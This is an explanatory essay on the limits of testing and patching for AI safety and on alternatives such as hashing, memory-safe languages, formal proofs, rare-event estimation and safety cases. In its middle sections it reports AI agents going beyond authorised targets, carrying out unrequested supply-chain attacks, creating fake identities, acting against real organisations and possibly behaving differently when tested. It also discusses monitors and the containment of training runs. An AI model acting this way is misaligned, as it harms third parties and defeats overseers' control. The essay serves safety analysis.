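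Ordinary conversations also contain few opportunities to do serious harm. Watching a chatbot help people with recipes and spreadsheets doesn't show how it would behave with access to a company's passwords. Like random tests, tests made from real use rarely include dangerous situations, so testers still have to invent them. To test an agent, they also have to simulate the computers and people it deals with, unless they let it act on real ones.

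Another approach is to adjust a model's internal states so that it acts as if it were talking to real users. This has worked on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside red teams often lack.

### What testers caught and missed in 2026

The strongest recent example of testing that found a dangerous failing before release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters.

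The record of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is more complicated. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model never went beyond its authorised target in one of the company's evaluations, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. But the UK's AISI, which tested a pre-release version in simulated environments, found that it often carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. The Next Web reported these rates in September:

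| Model | Went beyond the authorised target, OpenAI's test | Unrequested supply-chain attack, AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different actions in different settings, but someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem was solved. Socket adds that Astra also created fake identities in the independent tests.

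AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the 29.2% figure applies to the model rather than the product customers use. The attacks were also simulated, and a model that recognised this might have behaved differently with real targets. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, so finding a fault in testing doesn't by itself stop a model's release.

Sometimes the test itself exposes people to the failure. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* describes another AISI evaluation, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute found the behaviour only after the agents had acted outside the test, though it said it knew of no real-world harm.

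Other failures went unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. The company was also late to discover the Hugging Face attack. These were failures of monitoring as well as testing, because the company didn't see what its agents were doing at the time.

One can't calculate a detection rate by counting these cases. The list of missed failures includes only those that somebody eventually noticed, so a simple ratio would overstate how much red-teaming finds. A capture-recapture estimate comparing the red team's findings with failures reported after release would understate it, because developers will have fixed many of the faults the red team found, and those can't appear in the later reports. A fairer comparison would have a second team search an unpatched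 copy.

The frequency of the failures explains part of the difference. If a model attacks out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, ten runs have about a 97% chance of including at least one attack, provided the test gives the model an opportunity and someone checks the results. At the rate of Anthropic's break-ins, about one in 23,500 runs, testers would need about 70,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. To catch such a failure with a few hundred runs, a red team would have to guess which circumstances cause it.

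## What could replace testing and patching?

No method yet replaces testing and patching for a whole AI system, but four methods can replace part of it. Developers can redesign a system so that its safety no longer depends on a doubtful assumption, or prove mathematically that some faults are absent. They can also estimate how often a failure that no one has yet seen will happen, or set out the whole argument for a system's safety so that others can look for gaps in it.

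### Storing passwords without storing them

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to keep a file of them, but then every account is only as safe as that file. In MIRI's dialogue, the philanthropist suggests encrypting the file. The security professional answers that a computer able to decrypt the file must keep the key somewhere, so an attacker may steal the key too. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, since a bug that lets someone read the whole disk reveals them all, and the extra code for hiding keys may contain such a bug.

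The professional would store a one-way hash instead. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters by a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user chooses a password, the computer hashes it and keeps only the result. At each login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

| What the computer stores | What a thief learns from the disk | What security depends on |
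|---|---|---|
| The passwords | Every password | Nobody reads the file |
| Encrypted passwords and a key | Every password, after finding the key | Nobody reads both |
| Hashes | Values to check guesses against | Nobody can reverse the hash or guess the password |

The thief can still guess passwords. If a user chose 20 random characters, trying all 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10²⁰ years. If the user chose "password", the thief will find it almost immediately by hashing a list of common choices. Careful designers add a salt, a random string that differs for each account, before hashing. Someone who steals a million hashes must then work through the list a million times instead of once. A salt does little to protect a user with a bad password if the thief targets that user specifically. Another attack might read the password from memory while the user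 is logging in.

Hashing replaces one assumption with others that are easier to check, because cryptographers can study a hash function for years, whereas nobody can list every way of reading a disk. Yudkowsky would still hide the file as a second defence in case the hash is weak.

Engineers do the same with physical hazards. *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a switch that reverses an electric motor. If only one of the switch's two contacts moves, it short-circuits the battery and may start a fire. If the designer swaps the battery and the motor, the same fault short-circuits only the motor. The switch fails as often as before, but the failure no longer causes a fire.

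Yudkowsky suggested a similar change for advanced AI, in which operators approve the methods a system may use instead of banning the ones it may not. A list of bans has to anticipate every dangerous variant, which the programmers in Arbital's happiness story failed to do. With a list of approvals, a method nobody anticipated stays unused until someone has looked at it. But people want agents partly because agents find methods nobody listed. If operators approve something as broad as running code, they have approved nearly everything, and if they approve only narrow actions, the agent may not be worth having.

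### Memory-safe code in Android

A programming language can remove an assumption from millions of lines of code at once. C and C++ assume that the programmer gets lengths and addresses right. If one is wrong, the program may read or write memory outside the area set aside for it. Attackers often use these memory-safety bugs to take control of a program. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could have such bugs, and Rust programs stop when they detect an attempt to read or write past the end of a list.

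Google concentrated on writing new Android code in memory-safe languages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. OpenBSD's developers had kept adding vulnerabilities in new code while they removed old ones, whereas Google's policy prevents most new vulnerabilities of this one kind.

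Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single bug is very rough, but even if the true rate were five times higher, it would still be a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had much longer to search the older code.

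The one Rust bug was in code marked "unsafe", where the guarantee doesn't fully apply because the compiler can't check everything. Operating systems need some code like this, and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust. Google fixed the bug before any public release. Attackers couldn't have used it anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden areas.

Shah had doubted that developers could spare the time for methods with stronger guarantees. In Android, however, using Rust, a safer language than C++, also saved time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

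More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety, though, and those still need testing and patching. A compiler can reject code that reaches outside its memory, but no known training method can give a similar guarantee about a network, such as that it will never help a forger.

### What the proof of a kernel covers

Arbital describes security as a claim about all attacks. A mathematical proof is the natural way to establish such a claim, because it can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test.

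The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which other programs can use a computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof, checked by computer, that seL4's 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a formal specification requires. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof found another 144. The proof rules out whole classes of faults, such as writing past the end of a memory area, for any sequence of inputs.

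The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of lower-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, and proved that the kernel can keep programs from reading or altering each other's data. But these proofs don't cover leaks through timing, so they don't rule out someone learning a password by measuring delays. They also don't show that a program running on the kernel is safe.

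Attackers have also tested the kernel. In a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, a professional team began with full control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's software and could not break out to reach the flight controls. Schell would have warned that a failed attack shows little, but the kernel's proof gives an independent reason to think that a new team would fail too.

The main drawback is the labour required. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. At the same rate, a product with 30 million lines of code would take almost 70,000 person-years. Developers therefore usually keep the part they want to prove very small. This was also the best of the remedies in Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian.

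### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 other researchers, including Bengio and Russell, proposed extending this approach to AI under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

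The proof could cover the AI system itself or each plan it produces. Checking plans is more practical, because nobody would have to understand how the system produced them. For example, a factory's purchasing program could suggest any order, and a small proven program would let through only those within a budget. The advocates expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving, which could reduce the kind of labour that seL4 required.

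The main objection is that nobody can yet write a formal specification of harm in the physical world. Developers can define a memory area or a budget exactly, but to prove that a household robot will hurt no one, they would have to define "hurt" in terms of quantities in the world model. The model would also have to predict what happens when the robot leaves a pan near a toddler. If it leaves out the toddler's curiosity, the proof may be correct for the model but not hold in the real kitchen. The definition of harm could also have loopholes, and a planner that searches for the most efficient plan satisfying the definition would tend to find them.

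Each part of the proposal has weaker and stronger versions, and developers could start where specifications are easier to write. A proof that an agent's software can't open a network connection would be useful even without a definition of harm. It would not show that the agent's emails are honest, because no one has a formal definition of honesty either.

### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

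When nobody can prove that a failure is impossible, developers would at least like to know how likely it is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, calls this task low probability estimation. The goal is to estimate how often a model's output will have some property, over a stated distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to appear in random tests.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches. One, importance sampling, tests inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then corrects for having favoured them. Suppose a phrase appears in one input in a million, and a model fails on half of the inputs that contain it and on no others. A thousand random inputs will almost certainly contain no failure. If testers instead put the phrase in half of the thousand inputs, they will see about 250 failures. Their inputs make the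 phrase 500,000 times more common than it really is, so they divide the observed failure rate of 25% by 500,000 to get the true rate of 1 in 2 million.

The testers in this example already knew the phrase. ARC's methods get clues from the model itself, by calculating which changes to an input would raise the score the model gives to the target output. One method makes words that raise the score more common, treating each position in the text separately. The other changes an input one word at a time, in a random walk that favours higher scores, so it can also find combinations of words. ARC adapted this second method from an algorithm that writes jailbreaks.

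Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model will fail without needing to find a failure. Testers run the model on ordinary inputs, record the numbers it computes internally, and extrapolate from their distribution. In the simplest version, they record how far the score of the target output, the one that would count as a failure, falls below the winning score. If that gap follows a bell curve with an average of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, the target would win about once in 3.5 million inputs, because the gap would have to be five standard deviations smaller than average.

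ARC's better version splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Testers can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. About 65,000 inputs give more than 4 billion artificial combinations, and some of these may produce the target even though none of the real inputs did.

ARC tried these methods on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event was the model outputting a particular next token (a word or piece of a word), with a true probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than ARC's split-state method, and the simple bell-curve method was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen estimate. The random walk did best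 on the larger models, probably because combinations of words matter more in those models.

ARC nonetheless finds activation extrapolation more promising in the long run, because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. ARC gives the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. No one knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the outputs as random. Red teams would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only when it saw a secret code.

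These experiments differ greatly from real AI failures. A filter could easily block a single dangerous word, but the behaviour people worry about involves long plans and many actions. ARC also chose each word of the input independently, which produces gibberish rather than ordinary requests.

Several papers in 2026 made progress on parts of the problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on through eight levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100 million, but testers only have to measure chances of one in ten. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) moves closer to real agents by estimating how likely an agent is to do something rare on a fixed input.

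This year's results on extrapolation are more mixed. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that extreme results on measures of a model's writing, such as a readability score, were more likely than a bell curve would suggest. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimated a simple network's average output from its internal structure, with less computation than running it on many inputs. But the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose internal values are still random. Training gives those values the structure that makes a network useful or dangerous.

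If estimates like these became reliable, developers could train a model to lower them and reduce a risk that had never appeared in any test. A low estimate still wouldn't protect against an attacker who can search for bad inputs. To rule out even one bad input to Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program, developers would have to show that the probability of a bad input was below 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰.

### Safety cases

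Many industries that build dangerous systems combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how developers could apply the practice to advanced AI. The basic argument for doing so, made in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

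A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each has evidence behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research and three other organisations check parts of its safety work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, by examining four claims:

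- Training did not give the models an incentive for such subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Writing the claims out like this makes clear what they depend on. If monitors could miss the reasoning behind an attempt, the absence of known attempts among staff is much weaker evidence. Good behaviour under red-teaming is also weaker evidence if the model recognises tests. The list doesn't settle either question, but an outside reviewer can use it to see what to investigate, which a table of passed tests would not show.

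In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

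Some of OpenAI's guidelines respond to what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should review training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, set limits on evaluation awareness that can block a run if exceeded, keep records that agents can't alter, and have models from the current run attack their own containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The proposal covers only this kind of training, not the model's later use.

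The usual objection to safety cases is that their evidence still comes largely from tests. Two of the four claims that Apollo will assess concern how models behaved in tests or in use, and testers would probably check the monitors by trying them on examples. A safety case therefore has the same limits as its evidence. If it has to show a failure rate of one in a billion, it would still require hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

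OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October after adding safeguards. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A safety case that simply declared OpenAI's containment sound would have been wrong, and it took another search to find that out.

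In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's list but doubted that completing every item would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. He was uneasy about listing the risks one by one, and a search may well find a route that isn't on the list.

Safety cases can also go out of date. *Secure Systems Development* describes how the flight control software of the Boeing 737 Max relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Engineers wrongly assumed that pilots would cope with any failure, and nobody had updated the safety case's assumptions about pilots from the previous model of the 737. Two aircraft crashed. Since companies replace AI models every few months, they would have to revise the assumptions in their safety cases far more often than Boeing had to.

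### Right the first time, or quick to patch

*Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, an extract from Schneier's 2018 book, contrasts the tradition of designing out faults with that of patching them. Makers of aircraft, medicines and buildings try to get a design right first, because mistakes can kill people. Software companies release products early and rely on fixing them quickly. Neither approach suits a computer inside a car or a pacemaker. According to Schneier, changing one line of code in an aircraft can cost more than a million dollars and take a year because of recertification, which is far too slow if attackers already know about the fault.

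Schneier often criticizes patching, but he accepted that any piece of software becomes more secure as people find and fix its vulnerabilities. He also thought there was no better alternative. He argued that engineers lack the skill to get security right the first time, so they have to patch quickly and find ways to limit the damage in the meantime.

Some people in AI now want to move much further towards the older tradition. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay in October 2026. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

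Anderson's textbook describes how software companies have combined the two traditions. Designing everything in advance is often best when the requirements are clear, as with a compiler, or when there is only one attempt, as with a space probe. But most products evolve from earlier versions. Microsoft built Windows and Office by constant revision, but after heavy criticism of their security it introduced a more orderly process, in which developers consider likely attacks before writing code.

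Microsoft also changed how it patches. When someone finds a vulnerability in Windows, the company updates its programming tools to find similar mistakes in all its products, because a programmer who made the mistake once may have repeated it elsewhere. The patch then covers a whole class of faults, which makes the fourth premise of the security mindset argument less likely to hold. Automated tests also check after each change that old bugs haven't returned. Before such tests were common, IBM's engineers estimated that 15% of bug fixes introduced a new bug or brought back an old one.

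Trained networks fit the older tradition badly. Their developers can't state in detail what a good answer to every request would be, and there is no list of parts to check one at a time. Further training meant to fix one fault can change unrelated behaviour. Researchers have proved some properties of small networks, including experimental ones with 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but a large language model is far bigger and its tasks are much harder to specify.

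Developers choose the data, tasks and rewards used in training, and they can remove a task that rewards cheating before any model learns from it. Google's experience with Rust suggests that preventing flaws in this way can help more than repairing them faster. But a compiler checks each line of code definitively, while developers who have cleaned up the training tasks must still test the model to see what it learned.

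The software around a model is different, because people design it part by part. They decide which files an agent can open, which passwords it holds and whether it can reach the internet. They can secure these controls with methods ranging from hashing to formal proof. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so it no longer has to assume that a model in training would leave other people's computers alone. The controls can have faults, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

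This protection is strongest while a model is in training and needs little access to the outside world. OpenAI says it relies most on isolation and monitoring at that stage, and that the model's own alignment matters more as the model gains broader access during deployment. A company can keep an agent offline while it solves practice problems, but an agent that books flights and answers email has to be online.
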